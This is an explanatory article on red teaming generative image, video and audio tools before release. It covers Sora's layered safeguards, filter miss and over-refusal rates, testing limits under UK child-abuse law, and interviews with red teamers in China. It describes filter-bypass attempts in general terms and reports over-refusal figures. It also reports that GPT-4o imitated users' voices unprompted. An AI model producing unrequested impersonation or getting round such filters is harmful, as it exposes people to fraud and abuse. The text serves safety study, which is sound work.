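# Red teaming of generative media tools before release, and the early involvement of creators

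## What red teaming before release means, and how a media generator is guarded

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. Media generators are AI tools that produce images, video, speech or music from a written request or uploaded media, and their developers red team them in the months before release. An employee or outsider tries to make the tool produce, for example, a sexual image of a real person or a convincing video of an event that never happened, and records what worked. The developer can then repair the tool, restrict it or hold it back.

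Artists, performers and the owners of rights in their work have a particular stake in these tools, because many of them use generators professionally and because a generator can imitate what they make, or how they look and sound. Some developers run early access programmes, which let selected creators try a tool before the public can. These programmes often run alongside red teaming and are easy to confuse with it.

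Red teaming is loosely defined. The computer-security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" so that the defenders can improve. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) defines red teaming more broadly, as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", and includes harm that arises without an attacker. For instance, when outsiders tested the speech features of the company's GPT-4o model, it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed published exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counts as success. They warn that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

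### From war games to DALL·E 2

The term "red teaming" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from that game to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the US National Security Agency, which set up teams in the 1980s to attack classified computer systems. Companies hired similar "tiger teams" in the 1990s.

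The practice is recent in AI. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its image generator DALL·E 2, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red teaming from the launch of DALL·E 2, and describes its earlier work on the language model GPT-3 and the coding model Codex as preliminary risk assessment.

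Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice, which was to challenge the plan itself, including its assumptions, while there was still time to change it. AI companies mostly test systems they have already built. This criticism has some merit for media generators. OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, and although testers tried a bare version of the model early that year, red teamers got the product only in September, three months before its release. By then they could still influence filters and settings, but hardly whether the tool should exist.

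People confuse red teaming with related methods such as benchmarking. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model and marks the answers in a fixed way, so that results are comparable. A red teamer can change course after each output, and can therefore find what OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* calls risks "not yet quantifiable". However, a list of successful attacks doesn't show how often users would encounter those failures. In practice, the two methods overlap. Developers turn red teamers' best attacks into fixed test sets, and programs now generate attacks in bulk, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes as blurring the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

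An audit checks a system against a stated standard. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who believe they are being graded share less about their weak points. The terms should also be kept separate because passing an audit means that a system met the standard, whereas a red team may find nothing because it ran out of time.

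Beta testers use a product much as customers would, to find bugs and judge whether it is any good. After the red teaming of DALL·E 2, OpenAI opened a preview to a limited number of trusted users, who had made more than three million images by mid-May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The company used what it learned from them to improve its text filters. A beta test can evidently reveal safety problems too, but its participants are not trying to cause them. Artists' early access to a generator is usually much more like a beta test than red teaming.

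### Model and system

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained algorithms) from the system, which joins one or more models to data inputs, software, interfaces and other components. In a media generator, the model is the network that turns a request into pixels or sound. The system also includes filters, editing tools, account rules and the staff who enforce them. For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image model that the company built into its chatbot, ChatGPT, so requests reached the model through the chatbot.

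A red-team result means little unless the reader knows whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole system. A system can filter out most of the gore its model readily produces. A new editing tool can also create a gap in the safeguards even if the model has not changed, so OpenAI sometimes red teams products that contain no new model. The early-2024 tests of Sora used a version without production safeguards and showed what the model could produce. Later tests used the product with its safeguards at various stages of completion, which was closer to what the public would use.

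### One request through Sora

A safety stack is the set of safeguards that a request passes through. Sora is a useful historical case because OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes its stack in some detail. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the company wanted the computing power and staff for other work.

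Suppose that a user in December 2024 uploads a picture, types a sentence and asks for a twenty-second clip, the longest that Sora allowed.

**Checks on the text and the upload.** Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as allowed and prohibited, examine the user's text and uploads. Lists of blocked words catch the crudest requests. A customised GPT model assesses text and images together, since harmless text and a harmless image can combine into a prohibited request. Because a video takes a while to generate, OpenAI could run slower, more precise checks without adding to the user's wait. Other programs compare uploads with known child abuse material and estimate whether a person shown is under 18.

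These checks can both miss real problems and raise false alarms. When OpenAI tested its under-18 classifier on nearly 5,000 images, the classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic children. It also flagged 323 of 1,050 fictional children, such as cartoons and sketches, as real, although the company's policy allowed non-sexual pictures of that kind. Blocking a request that the rules allow is called over-refusal, and a 31% error rate on drawn children would be a serious nuisance to an animator. OpenAI accepted this trade-off for the time being, and acknowledged that age-prediction models may also underestimate the age of people from some racial groups.

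**Rewriting the prompt.** A language model then expands the user's sentence into a fuller description, mainly because detailed prompts give better video. OpenAI also used this step as a safeguard. The rewriting removed the names of public figures, replaced brands with generic objects and was meant to trigger when someone asked for the style of a living artist. But removing a name doesn't remove what the video model learned in training, so a prompt that describes a person or style without naming it may still reproduce it. The rewriting may also miss a name, or change a legitimate request so much that the result is no longer what the user wanted.

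Sora was a diffusion model, which started from something like television static and removed the noise over many steps until a video remained. To make harmful output less likely at this stage, OpenAI filtered the most explicit and violent material out of the data before training. An innocent prompt can still produce unwanted content. Filtering also has side effects. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes how an attempt to filter out sexualised images left DALL·E 2 producing fewer images of women overall.

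**Checks on the finished video.** Output classifiers checked for nudity, minors, violence and misuse of likeness, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice. They scanned only a sample of frames, two per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. At the 24 frames per second usual in film, a twenty-second clip has 480 frames, of which the child-safety check would cover 40 and the election check 20, so either check can miss something brief. Problems with motion or sequence are even harder to catch, because a frame may look fine alone but be a problem in the context of the whole video, as McDowell (2026) points out for the video company Runway in *Moderation in Real Time*.

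Two layers of checks that each stop 97% of bad requests will together let through almost nothing only if they miss different ones. On roughly 200 violating samples of nudity and suggestive content, OpenAI's input checks stopped 97.25%, and the figure after the output checks was 97.59%, a gain of about one sample. The two layers may have missed the same content, or the few prompts that got past the input checks may have led to harmless videos, which the output checks were right to pass. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

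If a check failed, the user got a refusal. Otherwise the video arrived with provenance data, which are watermarks or embedded records showing that AI made a file and with which tool. Sora attached a signed record under an industry standard called C2PA and, by default, a visible moving watermark. Both labels are easy to lose. OpenAI also kept an internal search tool to recognise its own videos. In its response to NIST, OpenAI conceded that anyone can strip the metadata, that social media platforms were removing it by default, and that cropping or resizing may destroy even an invisible watermark.

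Some misuse begins only after the user receives the file. A scene of a protest is legitimate fiction until somebody posts it as news, and no check on the file can show what caption it will be given. For such cases OpenAI relied on user reports, human review and account penalties.

Later systems keep this outline and fill in some gaps. Sora 2 generated sound, so OpenAI added checks on audio transcripts and written scene descriptions, and a model trained to reason about the content rules before a video goes out. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes these additions. A transcript would not reveal whose voice the speech resembles, because it records only the words. OpenAI acknowledges in *Launching Sora responsibly* that perfect protections for audio are difficult.

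The most recent figures are for still images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the whole stack on prompts written to cause violations, which are much harder than ordinary traffic. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the stack blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe image. The last figure was 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference is not statistically significant. The share of prompts that had to be blocked varied widely by type of content. About 90% of the political prompts led to a safe image, compared with only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The stack blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so a fault in the filters would matter far more there.

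Live video can't go through a final check before the user sees it, because the user watches each frame as the model produces it. Runway therefore checks the input quickly, sends frames to a fast classifier during the stream, and scans the complete video before allowing a download. McDowell says that checks take less than half a second on average, and that borderline inputs sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited content before the stream stopped.

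### Who the affected creators are

At least three groups of creators are involved, and they encounter the safety stack at different points. Developers tend to speak of them as a single group, "artists" or "the creative community."

Professional users, such as a film-maker sketching scenes or a designer preparing an advertisement, want control over the output. False refusals and watermarks across the picture hinder their work. The hundreds of visual artists, designers and film-makers who advised OpenAI before Sora's release belong mainly to this group, since the company consulted them on making the model useful to creative professionals.

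A generator can imitate the work of people who never use it. An illustrator with a recognisable style, for example, has an interest in what the training data contained and whether the prompt rewriting really triggers on living artists' names. Provenance tools matter to illustrators too, because a detector can wrongly label a human artist's picture as AI output. OpenAI said it was cautious about living artists' styles because it was still learning how the creative community used Sora. This is an odd reason, since the artists the rule protects may not use Sora.

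Consent is the main issue for people whose likeness a generator can copy, such as actors, singers and presenters. Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. Rules about likeness don't protect an illustrator's style, or vice versa.

These interests can conflict over a single feature. Artists with early access told OpenAI that making a video from a photograph of a real person was a powerful creative tool. It is also an obvious way to make a deepfake, and the company at first offered it only to a subset of users, under close monitoring. One person can also have conflicting interests. An actor who also directs might use a generator for storyboards, but also own films that it can imitate and have a face and voice that it can copy. That person might want both easy uploads of faces and strict limits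 on them.

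## What the tests look for in image, video and audio tools

Before a red team can start, someone has to decide which harms matter for the tool and describe each in enough detail for a reviewer to recognise it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest beginning each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Finding and ranking the answers is called threat modelling. At OpenAI, staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the earlier test results, and outside experts then refine or expand the list.

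The tests look for different risks in different tools. When testing the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own. It was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased depictions of people when testing the image generator DALL·E 3.

### From a worry to a written criterion

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, works through a hypothetical case in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). A social media company with many child users wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and its staff worry that the chatbot could encourage eating disorders. That worry is too broad to test as stated, because almost any picture of a thin person might be relevant.

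OpenAI's question helps to break down this case. The risk is images or text that make an eating disorder attractive or help someone sustain one. The people at risk are children on the service, some of whom are already ill. No one in this case intends harm, so Ofcom's hypothetical red team writes personas for two children. One comes across such content while asking about exercise, food or celebrities, and the other has an eating disorder and goes looking for it. They need different tests because the first child may never type a suspicious word, so a list of blocked terms would be of little use.

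The team then agrees on a definition and collects examples that meet it and examples that don't. Ofcom leaves the exact wording open, but a criterion for images might be: "An image breaks the rule if it presents dangerous thinness or self-starvation as something to admire or copy." A poster of an emaciated teenager under a slogan praising hunger clearly breaks the rule. An illustration of a patient talking to a doctor in a clinic's leaflet does not, even if the patient is just as thin.

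A before-and-after picture advertising a diet is borderline if the second figure is very slim but not obviously ill. Reviewers will disagree about such pictures, so the team has to either decide in advance whether they count as failures or record them separately. The choice affects the failure rate even if the chatbot stays the same.

A company can also start from its existing rules. When Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, paid outside hackers to attack its image features, it gave them about a hundred descriptions of images to try to produce, based on content its terms and guidelines prohibit. A list like that makes results easy to mark, but it only contains harms somebody has already thought of. Open-ended testing can find others. If a red teamer finds something troubling that no rule covers, OpenAI has to decide whether to write a new rule or change how the model behaves.

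### The main categories

OpenAI's outside testers red-teamed Sora 2 before its release in September 2025. They concentrated on violence and gore, self-harm, extremism, political persuasion, wrongdoing, and nudity and other sexual material, along with the rules on young people and likeness. They also tried to upload prohibited material and bypass the filters.

OpenAI published scores for its safeguards in six categories. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming through a version of the model built to comply with requests, graded the resulting videos, and then ran the safeguards on them. The table gives the share of unsafe content that the safeguards missed and the share of harmless content that they blocked.

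| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The company didn't say how many videos each category contained, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The table has no row for minors, copyrighted characters, artists' styles or stereotypes. OpenAI's 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 likewise reports sexual and political prompts separately.

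**Sexual content and intimate images.** For invented adults, the limit depends mostly on company policy, and one developer may accept a nude in a life-drawing style that another would not. For real people, it depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. Of two identical videos of an actor in a love scene, one may be work the actor agreed to and the other abuse. Sora 2 had extra classifiers intended to prevent nudity without consent in videos of real people, but a classifier that sees only the video is likely to block both videos.

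The law gives developers another reason to test for this. Under the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, making or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images has been an offence since 29 June 2026, with a maximum sentence of three years. A developer has a defence if it can prove it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone without consent. Red-team records would presumably be part of that proof.

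**Minors.** A sexual picture of a child is a violation whether it looks like a photograph or a cartoon, and regardless of the story around it. In other areas, the age of the person shown can turn an ordinary scene into a violation. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers were supposed to flag children holding alcoholic drinks but also flagged adults doing so. Mistaking adults for children therefore matters as well as mistaking children for adults, as with OpenAI's under-18 classifier. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to Sora 2 users who might be under 18, so testers had to try the same request from different kinds of account.

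**Violence, self-harm and extremism.** Reviewers have to consider whether a scene glorifies an attack or invites people to join in, because a war film and a recruitment video can contain the same explosion. Self-harm content is usually a violation if it encourages self-harm or gives instructions, while a drama about recovery may show scars and be harmless. Open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 found gaps in this area, as well as in sexual content and misleading images.

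Testing for hate and extremism also requires local knowledge. The safety company ActiveFence tested language models in seven languages, using native speakers who knew the local context. Its Bengali prompts, for example, drew on anti-Hindu phrases used by Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists. A reviewer without that background could easily approve an image that carried the same message in a caption or symbol.

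**Political deception.** A video of a candidate confessing to a crime may be satire in a comedy programme but fraud if someone posts it as news. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a rule against making videos of public figures from text requests, whatever the context. Testers could check this by seeing whether they recognised anyone in the videos.

This rule is easier to test than "no deception", but it covers different content. It blocks the comedy sketch but not a convincing video of a flood that never happened, since no public figure needs to appear in it. The published score is for prohibited political persuasion, a separate category that can include a manipulative campaign video with nothing faked in it and leave out a fake video that supports no candidate.

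**Face and voice.** Sora 2's cameo feature, later renamed characters, made consent easier to check because it recorded who had opted in and whom they allowed to use their face and voice. A video of a singer on stage was acceptable if the singer had given that user permission. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could also choose stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance or kept them out of embarrassing situations, so the same joke could break the rules when made about one person but not another.

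The rules also changed over time. In September 2025 Sora 2 refused uploads that showed a photorealistic person. By March 2026 users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed. Getting such a photograph accepted would therefore have been a fault in September but was normal use six months later. Because the new rule relied on the user's word, an obvious test was to see what a dishonest user could do. OpenAI restricted these videos more tightly than those made with registered characters, and more tightly again if the photograph included someone who looked young.

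**Characters and styles.** A copyrighted character has a recognisable costume, face and name, and a reviewer can compare the output with the original. But the reviewer can't see whether the user owns the character, has a licence or is making a parody that the law would allow. Style is much harder to judge. An illustrator may have dozens of imitators and may have learned from someone else, so it is difficult to say when a picture goes from being influenced by an artist to imitating them.

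A tester can easily check whether a tool accepts a request that names a living artist, but recognising a close imitation when the request doesn't name the artist takes someone who knows the artist's work well. This is one practical reason to involve artists in testing. For music, OpenAI said that Sora blocked attempts to imitate living artists or existing works, and that the company honoured takedown requests from creators who believed a video infringed their rights. However, a takedown happens only after the video is published, and creators have to find the copy themselves.

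**Stereotypes.** A single image usually can't show that a generator produces stereotypes, but if a hundred requests for "a surgeon" produce ninety-eight men, that pattern is worth reporting. Testers therefore have to judge a set of outputs against a stated comparison, such as the actual share of women among surgeons or an equal split. These comparisons give different results, and choosing between them is not a technical decision. The user's request matters too, since a film-maker who asks for an all-male operating theatre in 1900 may want an accurate scene.

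Ahmad and colleagues include bias among their areas of testing, asking where a model might show it and how that would affect particular uses. The Sora 2 card doesn't list bias among the categories its red teamers focused on.

**Over-refusal** occurs when a tool blocks a harmless request. Testers need harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because filters rarely block obviously harmless ones. Ofcom found that one developer's classifier treated images with belly buttons as sexual, which would be a nuisance to anyone working on a swimwear advertisement or a dance film.

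The Sora 2 scores show why developers should report both kinds of error. The safeguards stopped nearly all the unsafe self-harm content, but they also blocked 5.4% of the harmless content in that category, the highest rate of the six categories. A company might reasonably accept this because of the harm a miss could cause, but a director making a film about a suicidal teenager would have good reason to complain. A stricter filter doesn't always block more harmless work, though. The safeguards did better on both measures for sexual content with a likeness than for sexual content without one.

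### What sound and motion add

A reviewer can judge a still image at a glance but has to watch and listen to a video. According to Ofcom, reviewing video takes longer, costs more and makes the reviewer more likely to miss something. One person it interviewed said that red teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing. Tools that accept uploads add more work, because testers have to try combinations of a file and a request.

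Motion also adds ways for content to cause harm. A video can show how to inflict an injury, not just the result, and it can make the person in a portrait photograph appear to move and say words they never said. OpenAI set tighter rules for Sora than for its image generators, citing greater realism and the addition of motion and audio.

Sound adds speech, voices and music, each of which can break a different rule. A video of a friendly bank clerk may look harmless while the clerk reads out a scam. Checking the transcript can catch the scam, but not a voice that sounds like a particular actor's or background music that copies a song.

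GPT-4o was supposed to speak in one of a few preset voices, but during red teaming it sometimes imitated the user's voice. This shows why OpenAI's question about who poses a risk includes the words "or what", because the threat came from the model and the user was the person affected. Since nobody had made a malicious request, a list of such requests would not have included this case.

Ahmad and colleagues connect the finding with fraud and impersonation, but they also treat it as an ordinary product fault. OpenAI used the red-team data to build safeguards and tests that detect when the output departs from the preset voice. This is a neat solution because it doesn't require working out whose voice it is or whether that person agreed. The testers had a range of voices and accents, so their recordings also helped OpenAI check whether the model performed and refused consistently across them.

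The same solution would not work for a general video or speech generator, because its users want many different voices and there is no single correct one to compare with. The developer still has to answer the harder questions of resemblance and consent.

### Why testers can't simply try to make child abuse material

In most categories, a red teamer tries to produce prohibited content and sees whether the system stops them. For child sexual abuse material, that could be a crime. Ofcom explained in 2024 that UK law makes it an offence to make, possess, show or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones, or to attempt to. A successful attack would leave the tester with an illegal image, and even a refused request might count as an attempt. In *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images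 online and has them removed, adds the case of a tester who produces criminal imagery by accident.

Testers therefore use indirect methods. The child-safety organisation Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, it can probably combine them. Developers can also test individual safeguards on lawful material, for example by running an age classifier on ordinary pictures of children.

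These methods leave a large gap. Thorn's test concerns what the model has learned, but a developer may have put filters around a model that is capable of both. The tester isn't allowed to find out whether those filters would stop a determined offender. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) points out that developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a repair has worked. It also says that companies face legal obstacles or serious legal risk when they test for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A consenting adult could at least lend a face to a test for intimate images, but no such arrangement is possible with a child.

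The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which means it found 13 the year before.

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of organisations that ministers could authorise. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks of illegal material and to support the researchers' wellbeing. The plan covers child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

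The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the act, and the sections on testing came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State would then authorise particular testers, and could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The regulations could also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The government does not appear to have published any regulations yet, so testers can't yet rely on the defence.

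Under this power, a developer could test whether offenders could misuse its own general-purpose generator, and an organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation could examine a tool that it suspects somebody built to make abuse images. The second use will matter more once section 72 of the act takes effect. That section will make it a crime in England and Wales, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a generator made or adapted for creating child abuse images. Neighbouring sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. These offences were not yet in force in the August 2026 version of the act, but the list of offences that the testing defence can cover already includes them.

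Even with regulations in place, no developer would have to run the tests. The Decoder reported that child protection groups, including the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted them to be mandatory. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government about making AI model testing a legal requirement. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied on 2 February that the bill would ensure developers could test their models directly and that "no option is off the table". In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not commit to a legal duty to test.

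## How a testing campaign is organised

Once a developer has decided which harms matter, it has to organise the search for them. Ahmad and colleagues divide this work at OpenAI into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version they will test, providing an interface and instructions, and sorting the results so that some can become repeatable tests.

### Finding testers and telling them what to do

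A developer should choose testers according to what it doesn't know. To find out whether a video generator can produce believable footage of a rigged election, for example, it needs people who know how voting works in the countries concerned and what a false rumour there would look like. Ahmad and colleagues add that the right mix of testers may also depend on their education, gender, age, location and languages.

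Testers may be individual experts, university groups or companies that sell red teaming, and some developers offer prizes to the public. A developer's own staff may have to do all the testing if showing the tool to outsiders would cause legal problems or expose trade secrets.

Public events bring in people a company might never think to invite, but usually at a late stage. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three such events. They found that members of the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built, although the events taught people how these systems fail. An illustrator at such an event could show that a generator copies their style, but would have no say in what went into the training data.

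The interface affects what testers try. If they can reach the model through code, they can send it thousands of requests automatically. If they use the finished product, they are more likely to behave as customers would, and they can try its editing tools. OpenAI has also used specialised feedback platforms that show several outputs side by side. This helps with media generators, which can produce a harmless picture on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. But a platform that leads testers through fixed questions gives them less room to explore.

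Instructions to testers typically cover what the model can and can't do, which safeguards it has, which risks have priority and how to record results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often keeps the instructions open-ended. For a more structured test, it may specify the topic, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the report.

A typical record contains the request, the output, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for that rating. A video tester would probably also need to save any uploaded files and each editing step, or the developer might not be able to reproduce the result. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their record-keeping will have to change as testers work with more kinds of media and longer exchanges.

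When testing ends, staff compare each example with the company's rules. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company has the final say. Staff can then reuse the best examples in evaluations. For Sora, OpenAI built its evaluations from red teamers' attacks, requests from early users and prompts written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 prompts covered cases with few real examples, such as requests that produced suggestive videos by accident.

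### Four levels of access

Testers can only find faults in the version they see. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model can produce by itself, early enough to influence further training | Shows nothing about the safeguards, and may understate the model's abilities because an unfinished model is harder to use |
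| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what further training has added to its abilities | Doesn't show how safe the released product will be |
| Unreleased system with safeguards on both the model and the system | Whether at least some of the filters and other system safeguards work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that the released product will have |
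| Released product | How the whole system works, including monitoring and enforcement | Users already have access when the results arrive |

Suppose a tester asks for a video of a real politician taking a bribe. Without safeguards, the tester learns whether the model can depict the politician convincingly, although a poor likeness may only mean that the model is unfinished. With some safeguards, the tester might learn whether a chatbot that passes requests to the generator refuses this one. With a fuller system, the tester can learn whether the rewriting step removes the politician's name and whether the output classifiers catch the video. But the tester may have to wait for the released product to learn whether the company notices and closes the account of someone who makes fifty such attempts.

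A developer that tests only the fuller system, with its filters on, can miss how much of the system's safety depends on those filters. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, safety on sexual prompts depended on them.

Later training or a new filter can make the findings of early testing obsolete. Engineers may also have to prepare a version without safeguards specially for the early tests. Late testing gives a truer picture of the product, but a serious finding may delay the release. The obvious answer is to test at several stages, as OpenAI did with Sora. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale.

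### What OpenAI disclosed about Sora and Sora 2

Ahmad and colleagues list facts that a developer might publish about a campaign, including which versions were tested and when, the categories of harm, the testers' backgrounds and some of the examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI published much more of this information for Sora than for Sora 2.

| | Sora card, December 2024 | Sora 2 card, September 2025 |
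|---|---|---|
| Dates of testing | September to December 2024, after an earlier test at the start of the year | Not given |
| External testers | 20 named people and the company ScaleAI, with testers in nine countries | Members of OpenAI's Red Team Network, with no number, names or countries |
| Version tested | First a model without production safeguards, then the product as its safeguards developed | Not specified, although testers assessed existing and new safeguards |
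| Amount of testing | More than 15,000 generated outputs | Thousands of prompts in the final evaluation, with no total for the campaign |
| Findings | Several types of successful attack, with some of the resulting changes | A general statement that findings helped to tune the filters, blocklists and thresholds |

Naming the 20 testers lets readers look up their expertise and notice which kinds are missing. The total of 15,000 outputs gives a rough idea of the effort. If the named testers had produced all of them, they would have averaged 750 each, but the true average was presumably lower because ScaleAI's staff also took part. The Sora card doesn't show who tested which category, in which languages or for how long.

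Readers of the Sora 2 card can't make even that rough estimate. The introduction mentions OpenAI's internal red teamers and a later section mentions external testers, but the card doesn't give the number of testers, the dates of their work or how they divided it. These omissions don't mean that OpenAI tested Sora 2 less thoroughly. The company may have had good reasons for leaving out names, such as the testers' privacy, but privacy wouldn't explain the missing dates and numbers.

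The Sora 2 card is better in one respect, since its scores cover more categories and show over-refusal in each. However, those scores come from prompts that the red teaming produced, so even a score of 99% doesn't measure resistance to an attack that nobody on the team thought of. Readers need to know who was on the team to judge how likely it is to have missed one.

### Red teaming inside companies in China

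Developers' published accounts rarely describe arguments with managers or tests that were stopped. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked practitioners about such things. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it, including company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager, recruited through social networks and personal referrals. Two of the interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

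The daily work resembled OpenAI's four steps, but attack and defence were less separate. A tester at one technology company began the day by reading about new models and threats. He then planned tests with colleagues, set up the test environment, simulated attacks, wrote a report and suggested fixes to the relevant departments. Another company recruited unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers.

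Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. At that stage, a finding about the basic design may require expensive, unplanned work, so managers have a reason not to want such findings. Ren and colleagues call this **organisational resistance**.

One contractor's team tested a weather-prediction system and found a way to pause its connected sensors. The team also made the system generate false reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. The managers later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

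The second obstacle, which the researchers call **organisational mediocracy**, is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She thought being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Four testers at a social media company divided a list of prohibited keywords between them and discussed little else. Another participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and tried to make a chatbot repeat them.

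Habit can also narrow the search, a problem Ren and colleagues call **organisational inertia**. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model may attack only the weaknesses they expect from that training. One manager told testers to use their imagination and skip methods already described online. The manager assumed the engineers had fixed those, but testers can't know that without trying them.

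These obstacles help explain why some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. The testers seldom had research about the people they were supposed to protect. When interviewers asked who those people were, their answers included teenagers, people who easily believe others and "only consumers" of the company's platform. Testers with such a vague idea of the user would find it hard to predict what might harm a particular person.

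A search for prohibited words would miss some problems with how people react to a tool, and expert advice didn't always reveal them either. One company building an AI therapy tool consulted psychologists, who knew the standard questionnaires but not how people would react when a machine sent them. Some users found the questionnaires confusing or became impatient, so the company shortened them. In another project, a user survey suggested that an older person who received one false weather alert might never trust the technology again.

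Ren and colleagues therefore recommend involving red teamers throughout development and including both vulnerable and malicious users in the research. The recommendation is sensible, but the study doesn't test it. It also doesn't count the harms teams found before and after release, so it is more useful for understanding how late discoveries can happen than for judging how common they are.

The results may not apply everywhere. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had worked in red teaming for less than a year. Five were university researchers. In the study's breakdown of 15 participants, 12 worked mainly on text and eight had tested image models, but only two had tested video and two audio. Personal referrals may also have brought in people with similar complaints. The government keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, and a Hollywood studio's video generator would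 raise different issues. But companies outside China also face pressure to release products on time, so the account of resistance probably applies more widely than that of keyword lists.

### Pay, confidentiality and independence

Ahmad and colleagues list fair compensation among the ways to protect testers, but give no rates. Neither Sora card has any information about pay. Pay affects who takes part, because a salaried academic can afford an unpaid week of testing more easily than a freelance animator. Some artists with early access to Sora publicly protested about unpaid testing.

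Apart from any pay, testers get to see a new model before their competitors do, which could help them publish research or start a business. Ahmad and colleagues treat this as an unfair advantage that developers need to address. Early access also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which might not invite them back after a harsh report.

Companies usually want testers to keep their findings secret. They have a legitimate reason, because a method for producing fake nudes could spread quickly if a tester published it before the company fixed the tool. But secrecy can also prevent a tester from warning the public about a fault the company has decided to ignore. It can isolate testers who need to talk about disturbing work, so a confidentiality agreement should at least allow them to speak to a therapist.

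External testers are more independent than employees because their careers don't depend on the product. Ahmad and colleagues say that using them reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But external testers aren't fully independent if the developer chooses them, decides what they see and writes the only public account of their work. According to the Sora card, taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans for release. That statement protects the testers' reputations, but readers can't tell from it whether any of them objected to the release.

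Red teams within a company can be even less independent. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a basic flaw in a senior engineer's design has little power to insist on a fix.

### Harm to the testers

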